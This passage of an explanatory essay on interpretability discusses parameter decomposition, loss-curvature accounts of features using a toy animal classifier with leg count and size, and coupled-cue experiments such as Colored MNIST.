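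Braun and colleagues say that components are steps in a network's algorithm rather than representations of properties. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. For the merged component, that property is the presence of an animal. Once spiders separate leg count from size, the leg-count component is active for any animal and the size component for any animal except a spider. The definition doesn't yield "leg count" or "size" as the feature in either case, because it identifies when the component is used, not the quantity it works with.

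The merger also gives little information about how the two tracks are connected. They could have separate animal detectors, share one, or run in a chain. In all three cases, the same pictures need the leg track and the size track, so the grouping would be the same.

The grouping depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If we decompose the classifier with the spider class using pictures without spiders, leg count and size merge again, although no weight has changed. A researcher who reports that two mechanisms are one should therefore say which inputs the decomposition used.

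The language model provides a real example of inputs that separate two mechanisms. To process "The princess lost", it needs both the pieces that carry femaleness and the pieces that respond to the verb. When Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) changed "princess" to "prince", 95 of the 150 pieces appeared again at the same positions, including those for the verb, but not those that carried femaleness. If all the sentences had been about princesses, the two groups would have been used together every time, giving no reason to separate them. For an image classifier, the researcher could look for pictures that separate mechanisms in the same way, such as a picture of an animal whose class depends on legs alone.

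### How sharply the loss curves

Removing a component is a large change to the network, but we can also study how small changes to the weights affect the loss. At a minimum of the loss, some directions are flat and in others the loss rises steeply. The curvature in a direction measures how steeply the loss rises.

Suppose a linear readout computes w₁l + w₂s, where l and s are leg count and size rescaled so that the mean of each one's square is 1. In the collection where one picture in five shows an animal, this gives l = L/√2 and s = √2S. With half the mean squared error as the loss, moving the weights from their best values by a and b raises the loss by

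½ mean[(al + bs)²] = ½(a² + b² + 1.8ab)

because the mean of l times s is 0.9. The curvature is largest, at 1.9, when both weights change equally in the same direction, and smallest, at 0.1, when they change equally in opposite directions. The corresponding readings of the picture are (L + 2S)/2 and (L − 2S)/2:

| Picture | (L + 2S)/2 | (L − 2S)/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparrow | 2 | 0 |
| Ostrich | 3 | −1 |
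| Cat | 3 | 1 |
| Horse | 4 | 0 |
| No animal | 0 | 0 |

The weak direction responds only to cats and ostriches. If we replace them with more sparrows and horses, the curvatures become 2 and 0. The loss is then flat in the weak direction, so training on those pictures can't determine how the readout should divide its weight between leg count and size.

Bushnaq claims that, in general, a network's orthogonal features correspond to the directions in which its loss curves. Two features are orthogonal in this sense if their product averages to 0 over the data. L + 2S and L − 2S are orthogonal, but L and S are not. On this account, the readout has two features when the data include cats and ostriches, and one when both animals are absent.

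One objection is that this merely stipulates what counts as a feature. Curvature measures how many independent readings the data can determine, but calling those readings the network's features needs further argument. The example supports the objection, because the causal model that explained the swaps used leg count and size, whereas the curvature picks out L + 2S, roughly the overall amount of animal, and L − 2S, a contrast between cats and ostriches.

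The directions also depend on how we scale the inputs. Without the rescaling, the curvatures are about 2.42 and 0.08, and the weak direction measures roughly L − 2.1S, so it also responds slightly to sparrows and horses. If we use only the four animals and measure rescaled leg count and size from their averages, the curvature is the same in every direction. We can then tell that there are two quantities, but we have no reason to choose leg count and size over any rotation of them, as with the identity matrix.

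Curvature and parameter decomposition are related, because a piece that a picture doesn't need is a direction in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Local loss landscape decomposition (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) uses small changes to the weights to look for such structure. According to Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), it finds low-rank directions in the weights, a few of which can reconstruct the gradient for each input. This is the gradient of a loss that compares the network's output with a baseline output.

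Their own method is stricter because it requires that an unneeded piece can be removed completely. A direction may be flat for small changes and still matter for large ones. For instance, a ReLU unit whose total is −1 outputs 0. Raising the total by 0.5 leaves the output at 0, but raising it by 3 makes the unit active. Local methods would miss that effect, which matters if the claim is that the network can do without the piece.

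### Digits with patterns and colours

Experiments with coupled cues are closer to the image classifier case than the language model is, although they don't decompose all the weights. In one, experimenters trained a network on digits mixed with patterns, then ablated the two cues separately. The network was about 95% accurate on the mixture and more than 50% accurate with only one of the cues.

The network's accuracy on single cues suggests that it could use each cue without the other, which a template for the whole combination could not do. But a picture with one cue missing also differs from the mixtures, so some of the lost accuracy may come from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. Ablating the two parts separately, like any double dissociation, also doesn't show whether they share a detector upstream.

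A 2026 study used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is linked to the digit. The network used four of its 32 units, three for the digit and one for the colour. A network can therefore keep two linked cues in different units, but one small network is weak evidence about classifiers in general. Colour is also much easier to read from pixels than an animal's size or leg count, which may be why a single unit was enough.

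Every coloured digit has both a shape and a colour. If the network needed all four units for every picture, grouping units that are used together would put all four in one component, even though three respond to the digit and one to the colour.
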